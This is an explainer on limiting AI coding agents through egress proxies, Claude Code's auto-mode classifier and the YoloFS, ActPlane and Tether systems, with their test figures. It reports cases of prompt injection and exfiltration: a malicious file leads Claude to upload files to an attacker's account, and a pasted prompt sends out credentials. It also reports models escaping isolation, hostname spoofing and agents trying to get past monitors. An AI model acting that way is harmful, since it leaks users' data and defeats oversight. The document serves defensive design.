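Limiting which files a program can access doesn't stop it from sending out the ones it can read. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past their isolation from the internet during internal tests and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Restoring a repository from its history can't undo that harm.

Egress control limits the network destinations a process can contact. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested hostname against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty. Tools that don't use the proxy, including most database drivers, fail even if their destination is on the list.

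By default, the proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt traffic, so a program can sometimes disguise its real destination. Anthropic says developers who need a stronger guarantee should use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

Even a correctly enforced list of allowed addresses can permit a leak. Cowork's proxy allowed `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork can't work without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could include hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to the same address.

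Allowing a domain therefore allows everything programs can do through it. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept requests to the service only if they carry the session's own token. The shop's developer has the same problem with the npm registry, which supplies JavaScript packages but also accepts uploads. A mirror that only serves downloads would be safer.

Anthropic found that gVisor, seccomp and its hypervisor had been dependable, but the proxy it had written itself failed. This is a reason for developers to use established tools for the isolation boundary and keep their own additions small.

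Egress control can also protect a password that the tests need. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder, then have the proxy insert the real password in requests to chosen hosts. The command can then log in without holding the password. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, a feature that Anthropic still calls experimental.

Zhu and colleagues tested how network isolation affected security and task completion in six harnesses running the same model. They gave agents ordinary coding tasks in projects that contained planted attacks, then checked separately whether the agents had done the work and whether the attacks had succeeded. Network isolation reduced the success rate of attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the share of checks on their work that agents passed by 24.5 percentage points. Nearly all the additional failed checks required a network connection.

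Limits on file paths had a better trade-off, reducing attack success by 48.1 percentage points while leaving task performance almost unchanged. The network figures come from only two tasks, both of which needed connections. Network isolation would hinder a repair like the shop's much less, because its tests can run offline.

For work that needs the network, a list of approved destinations is a sensible compromise. OpenAI uses one for its own Codex sessions, which can reach expected destinations but need approval for unfamiliar ones.

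### Approval by a classifier

A sandbox limits what an action can reach, while a classifier approves or blocks the action itself. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier normally reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, but not file reads or most edits inside it.

The classifier compares each action with the user's request and a set of rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending data to outsiders and weakening security settings. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, so the classifier should block the deletion.

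Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue that an action is safe, and instructions planted in a file don't reach the classifier directly. But these omissions also remove useful evidence. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier's input doesn't show whether the ID came from a search or the agent made it up.

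Classification has two stages. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions that this check flags. Anthropic's initial tests show the effect of the second stage:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
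| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Auto mode missed about 17% of the 52 overeager actions, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

Later results are better, though they come from different tests. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks for Anthropic to test auto mode. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were artificial and don't show the miss rate in ordinary use.

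Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks even with no permission checks.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked in a test of 128 ambiguous server-management scenarios. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which never reached the classifier. The scenarios were much harder than ordinary work, but they show that even an accurate classifier can block only the actions that the harness sends to it.

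Zhu and colleagues tested a different model as a reviewer. Planted attacks succeeded 95.6% of the time when the harnesses approved everything and 29.2% when the model reviewed requests. The reviewer also interfered with legitimate work, and agents passed 77.1% of task checks, down from 95.4%. These figures don't measure auto mode, which uses Anthropic's own classifier, but they suggest that review by a model can be a substantial safeguard and still miss many attacks.

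### Why a fixed boundary needs a classifier, and the reverse

Even a low miss rate adds up over a long session. If an agent attempted three harmful actions and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one getting through would be:

```
1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%
```

This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent. Claude Code also limits repeated attempts by handing control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to take over, it ends the run. A sandbox limits the damage from any action the classifier misses, because the action still can't reach a forbidden file or server.

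A sandbox is also needed when the user's own instructions are harmful. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that contained ordinary set-up steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the request came from the user, but blocking access to the credentials file or the network connection would have prevented the leak.

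A classifier can judge actions that the boundary has to permit. For example, an agent that may push to GitHub can push a fix to its own branch or overwrite a colleague's work. Both pushes use the same server and credentials, but they differ in whether the user asked for them.

Codex combines a sandbox with automated approval, applying the sandbox first. An optional reviewer model considers only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox or contacting a blocked address. If the review fails or times out, Codex blocks the action. This suits unattended work because routine commands need no review and mistaken approvals are limited to the exceptions. The shop's narrow repair needs only the sandbox and the existing rules. A classifier is more useful for open-ended work, whose needs are harder to predict.

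The table compares these designs with path rules, hooks and automatic commits:

| Design | Coverage | Visibility | Reversibility | Set-up cost | Dependence on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path rules | File tools and some shell commands | Refused requests | None | Low | Has to choose the right paths |
| Hooks | Tool calls that match | Requests and reported results, if a hook logs them | None, unless a hook saves copies | Medium, since someone has to write and test scripts | Has to maintain the scripts |
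| Automatic commits | Tracked files, whichever program changes them | The changes, but not reads or network traffic | Good for tracked files | Low | Has to notice a bad change |
| Process sandbox | Shell commands and their child processes, or the whole harness if it runs inside | Some blocked actions, but no list of permitted changes | None | Low at first, higher if tools need exceptions | Has to set limits and may have to judge reruns |
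| Container | Every process inside | Depends on the logs the developer sets up | Discarding it removes internal changes, but not changes to shared folders | Medium | Has to choose folders, credentials and network access |
| Virtual machine | Every process inside, with a separate kernel | Poor for security software on the host | Same as a container | High, unless a product includes it | Has to choose folders and network access |
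| Egress control | Network connections from contained processes | Destinations, but contents only if the proxy decrypts them | None | Medium | Has to choose domains and may have to approve new ones |
| Classifier | Actions that the harness sends to it | Blocked actions and the reasons | None | Low | Has to state the task clearly and review high-stakes actions |

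## Systems that check the effects of a command on files

A sandbox can stop the shop's tests from opening `.env`, but it doesn't list which permitted files the tests changed. Three research systems from 2026 observe what a command does as it runs. YoloFS holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. ActPlane tracks where data may have gone and which steps have already happened. Tether gives each command a trial run and keeps the results only if they follow a policy.

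These systems all check operations in the kernel instead of relying on the text of the shell command. A single kernel rule can protect a saved receipt from an edit, a rename or a test run.

### YoloFS: changes that wait for approval

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits on top of the ordinary one. A hook starts each of the agent's commands with YoloFS as the command's entire filesystem, so every file access by the command or any program it starts goes through YoloFS.

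YoloFS uses copy-on-write staging. When a program opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store, and the program changes the copy. When a program deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as missing but leaves the original on disk. The agent's later commands use the staged versions, so the agent can continue working as if the changes were real. Only the user can apply the changes to the original files.

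YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still examine them.

Frequent snapshots are practical because YoloFS stores the history separately from the current state. A table in memory records the current location of every changed file, and a journal lists the changes in order. Each snapshot adds a marker to the journal, and the next write to a staged file goes to a new copy. Ordinary file accesses use only the table, so they don't slow down as the journal grows. OverlayFS, the standard Linux tool for staging, needs another layer for each snapshot and failed at about 50 snapshots in Zhong and colleagues' tests.

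Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also enforces path rules. When a program tries to access a path under an `ask` rule, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can turn the answer into a lasting rule, and YoloFS's *Design and implementation* recommends putting that rule on a parent directory so that later accesses below it don't prompt again. Bubblewrap and Landlock can't wait for an answer because they decide each access by the limits already in place.

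### One test run in the shop

Suppose the developer lets the agent read and change everything in `shop/` except `.env`, which has an `ask` rule. The agent then runs `npm test`:

1. The hook sends the command to YoloFS as `yolo run -- npm test`.
2. The test program tries to open `.env`. YoloFS pauses it and asks the developer, who refuses and chooses not to be asked again. The test program gets an error and continues with its default settings.
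3. The test program rewrites `tests/golden/receipt.txt`. The new version goes into the store, and the original stays as it was.
4. One test deletes customers from `data/orders.db`. YoloFS has already copied the database, so the real one keeps its customers.
5. The tests end. YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a summary with the refused access and the two changed files.
6. The agent returns to the previous snapshot, turns off automatic updates to saved answers and runs the tests again.
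7. At the end of the session, the developer reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them.

Step 6 happens only if the agent recognises the problem. If it doesn't, the developer can still reject the changes in step 7. This protects the orders database even though Git ignores it, and lets the tests write to the database without a separate test copy. But the summary shows only that the database changed, so the developer would have to compare the two versions to find the missing customers.

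The shop's existing scripts would need some changes. Claude Code runs hooks outside YoloFS, so `record.py` and `gate.py` would normally find the original files instead of the staged ones. The permission rule for `npm test` would have to match the longer command. The developer should also test whether YoloFS stages edits by the harness's own file tools, since the hook mainly routes commands.

YoloFS's protection depends on the Linux kernel, 2,700 lines of kernel code, an 8,000-line command-line program and the hook. The kernel code blocks any attempt from inside YoloFS to change a rule, answer a permission request or accept the changes. If the hook fails open, the command runs directly on the real files, so the hook needs the `onFailure` setting described earlier.

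### Hidden damage and routine tasks

Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks to test whether agents could correct their own mistakes. In each task, a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose source code the agent didn't have. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code.

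| Configuration | Model | Result in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The agent reversed the damage in 8 and left 3 for the user to reject |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Damage in 10, and the agent asked the user in 1 |
| Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Asked the user in all 11 |
| Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Damage in 10, and the agent asked the user in 1 |
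| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | Damage in 9, and the command didn't run in 2 |

Codex asked about the command without stating its effects, so a user could easily have approved the damage. With YoloFS, the agent received the list of changes but no instruction to look for destructive ones.

In the three tasks that the agent didn't correct, the damage seemed to fit the request. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new directory and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment.

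These results are good evidence that agents can use a list of effects, but the 8 out of 11 result may not carry over to larger projects. A deleted source file is obvious in a project of 41 lines, but a real build may change thousands of files. The experiment also didn't test whether people would reject the other three changes. Reviewers who approve permission requests without much thought may accept staged changes just as quickly.

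A second experiment covered 112 routine tasks, each with one operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. It averaged 0.4 interruptions per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9 without it. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. YoloFS did not prompt the user about files inside the project, because it could stage any changes to them.

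The test program always chose "allow", so this experiment measured convenience rather than safety. The researchers also used Claude Code 2.1.45, released before auto mode became the usual starting mode, so the saving for current users is probably smaller.

YoloFS added little delay. It read and wrote staged files about as fast as the ordinary filesystem, and accepting more than 100,000 files after a session of work on the Linux kernel took an extra 3.5 seconds.

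### ActPlane: labels that follow data

Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane to check operations inside the kernel as they happen, without a staging layer. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs at chosen points in the kernel. ActPlane's programs run when a process starts another program, accesses a file or connects to the network.

ActPlane uses information-flow control to enforce rules that depend on events at different times. It attaches labels to processes, files and network addresses and passes them along as data moves. For example, if a rule labels `.env` as "secret", a process that reads the file gets the label, and so does any file that process writes afterwards. Another rule can then block the process from connecting to an outside server.

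Labels normally stay for the whole session, because removing one too early could hide a leak, so they can also spread to harmless data.

Labels also let ActPlane identify the agent's processes. A version of the Go project's tests-before-commit rule for the shop could look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
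    since write "src/**"
  because "Run npm test before committing."
```

The first line labels the Claude Code process, and every program it starts inherits the label. `gate.py` misses a commit made inside a script, but the rule covers it because Git still has to start as a process. When the developer commits from another terminal, the Git process has no label, so the rule doesn't affect it.

A second rule could do the same for `tests/`, but the saved answers would still need a rule that blocks writes, because a test run can overwrite them and then pass.

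ActPlane rules can have three effects. `notify` warns the agent but lets the operation proceed, `block` prevents the operation, and `kill` ends the process after the operation. For `.env`, `block` is the right choice because killing a process after it has read a password may be too late. In each case, ActPlane can give the agent the reason written in the rule.

### Why agents may add rules but not weaken them

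ActPlane lets the agent turn instructions such as "run the tests" into rules with exact commands. If the agent could also change the developer's rules, it could remove them by mistake or because of an injected instruction.

ActPlane therefore gives priority to rules loaded before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for itself and its subagents, but a checker in the kernel rejects any change that removes or weakens an inherited rule. The checker also stops the agent from creating a label that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule. At worst, the agent adds no useful rules, and the developer's rules still apply.

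These guarantees depend on the kernel, about 1,800 lines of enforcement code and the developer's own rules. Zheng and colleagues leave the compiler that translates the rules off this list, arguing that its faults can weaken only the agent's additions. This seems too generous, because the developer's rules go through the same compiler and a wrong translation would weaken them too.

### ActPlane's results

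Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane with 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, an agent produced two examples of work that complied with it and three that broke it, either directly or through another program. The main test used the model Qwen3.6-27B as both the agent and the judge of each outcome.

| Approach | Violations resolved, out of 114 | Wrong interventions, out of 76 compliant cases |
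|---|---|---|
| A model reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns check each tool call | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks labels between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three other approaches, mainly because it also detected violations inside scripts and other programs. It resolved 3.2 times as many as its own engine without explanations.

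When ActPlane gave the agent a reason, the agent corrected its behaviour after 98% of detections. Without explanations, ActPlane detected almost as many violations, but the agent corrected its behaviour after only 31% of detections. The shop could easily add a similar feature to its hooks by always including what the agent should do instead in their messages.

The judge also counted a case as "resolved" if the agent received a warning and could then try to comply, even if the forbidden action had already happened. ActPlane intervened wrongly in nearly a quarter of the compliant cases, usually because an agent had written a rule too broadly. The researchers let the rule-writing agent revise its rules once, and the new rules caught 26 of the 28 missed violations. But the agent had received evidence from those same cases, so this doesn't show how well the revised rules would handle new ones.

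With 32 rules, ActPlane made a replay of an agent's work take 1.9% longer and a build of the Linux kernel take 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%.

Another test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace tasks that ask an agent to do something unsafe. Before each task, a separate agent wrote ActPlane rules from the task description. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended in unsafe behaviour, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

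The 28 cases ActPlane missed involved harmful chat messages, harmful file contents and changes inside services such as databases. It may also do worse against unexpected dangers, because many of the task descriptions named the files or commands that the rules needed to block.

### Tether: a trial run for each command

Tether, built by Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, combines staging with labels. It runs each command in a disposable OverlayFS layer, while the program strace records its system calls and a proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether translates these records into 11 basic actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks each one against the policy. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the file changes to the real project; otherwise it discards them.

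If a command needs the reply to a request, the proxy can't hold the request until the command finishes, so it checks the request against what has happened so far. Once the proxy forwards the request, Tether can't take it back, even if a later part of the command breaks a rule. Ligatti and colleagues described the same limit in their example of the email and its reply.

Every file in Tether has a confidentiality label on a scale from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. The agent has a label too, which reflects the most confidential data to have entered the model's context. Leaving out some details about directories, the labels change like this:

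```
read(f):       agent's label becomes max(agent's label, label of f)
write(f):      label of f becomes max(label of f, agent's label)
copy(f, g):    label of g becomes label of f
upload(f, h):  no labels change
```

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a company's inventory, which is Sensitive, and a status report, which starts as Public. The policy permits uploads of Public files only:

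| Step | What the command does | Label of the report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uploads the report to GitHub | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copies the inventory over the report | Changes from Public to Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Uploads the report to GitHub again | Sensitive | Refuse |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so no check of their text could distinguish them. A sandbox that allows or forbids GitHub as a whole would also treat them alike. Because every copy keeps the label, the same rule works however many times the inventory is copied before the upload. The agent can still upload an unrelated Public report.

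Copying the inventory doesn't raise the agent's own label, because the contents never reach the model. If the agent printed the inventory instead, the agent's label would become Sensitive, and Tether's full policy would then stop it from uploading even Public files to outside sites.

### What the proofs cover

Tether's policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language whose software can check mathematical proofs. This lets a developer prove that a policy has a certain property over every possible sequence of actions. One of the seven properties that Sistla and colleagues proved is that Secret data never enters the agent's context:

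```
if the agent's label is at most Sensitive at the start,
it is at most Sensitive after any sequence of allowed actions
```

The proof works one action at a time. Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise the agent's label, and the policy blocks both if the source is Secret. Either action, when allowed, sets the agent's label to the maximum of its current label and the source's label. Both are at most Sensitive, so the new label is too. The same holds for each later action, however long the session.

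The proof covers the policy but not the translation from system calls into actions. If Tether fails to record that a program read `.env`, the agent's label stays too low and later decisions may be wrong. Tether therefore depends on the correctness of the kernel, strace, the staging layer, the proxy, its own translation code and Lean.

The researchers tested the translation with automatically generated file operations and with an agent that tried to get past Tether. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the researchers fixed the faults it exposed. This result is encouraging, but the test had only ten tasks and excluded actions that Tether doesn't model.

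### Tether's results

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. They compared Tether with an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode that used Claude Sonnet 5:

| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful sessions blocked | Harmless sessions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
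| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto mode | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Auto mode | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |

When the researchers gave auto mode Tether's policy, it wrongly blocked fewer sessions (14.7% and 1.7%), but it still missed some harmful ones.

Tether's perfect score applies only to sessions that were "in scope", meaning that Tether could trace and model every action. This excludes sessions with background processes or database operations, as well as harm that depends on meaning, such as a bad change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers estimate that judging 28.2% of the sessions in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena would require checking the content. They also left out sessions they couldn't replay.

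The comparison favours Tether because auto mode can at least try to judge the excluded sessions. The researchers had also refined Tether's policy by testing it on benchmark sessions, so the results don't show how well it would work on unfamiliar tasks. They are still strong evidence that tracing can reveal what a script does when a model reviewing the command can't detect it.

Tether can block background processes and databases altogether instead of modelling them. In the shop, that would stop any test that opens `data/orders.db`.

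Of the 74 sessions that Tether wrongly blocked, 50 made unrequested changes to protected system files, often while installing a package, and another 7 contacted an undeclared server. A developer might welcome a question in either case. The other 17 ran broad searches that happened to open confidential files. In the shop, a search of the whole project could open `.env` and cause Tether to block later work, even if the agent never used the password.

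A false-positive rate of 5% can still be a nuisance, because harmful sessions are rare. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, and Tether blocked all of those and 5% of the rest, only about 2% of the blocked sessions would be harmful:

```
1 ÷ (1 + 0.05 × 999) ≈ 2%
```

A developer who kept finding that blocked sessions were harmless might start overriding Tether without checking, much as users do with permission prompts.

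### Comparing the three systems

| | YoloFS | ActPlane | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret the agent has already read | Doesn't control where it goes next | Can block connections by processes with the secret's label | Can refuse uploads after the agent or a file receives the secret's label |
| External services | Outside its scope | Can block a connection, but doesn't track changes inside the service | Checks requests before forwarding them, but doesn't model database operations |
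| Undoing file changes | The agent can return to any snapshot, and the user can reject everything | No | Discards the changes of a refused command, but can't undo an accepted one |
| Operating system | Linux 6.8 and 7.0 | Linux with eBPF, tested on version 6.15 | Linux |
| Readiness | Open source, with support for Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI | Open source, and works with different harnesses | Prototype, slowed considerably by strace |

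All three systems can also stop the agent from reading `.env` in the first place, which is safer than tracking the password afterwards.

YoloFS would be the most useful addition for the shop, because it protects the orders database and shows the developer what each test run changed. ActPlane would be more useful for enforcing the order of tests and commits, and Tether for work that requires the agent to both handle confidential files and use the network. A developer who wants to try YoloFS should start in a Linux virtual machine with a clone of the repository and invented customer data, so that a fault in the new kernel code can't damage anything important. The virtual machine also needs limits on outbound traffic, because YoloFS doesn't restrict the network.
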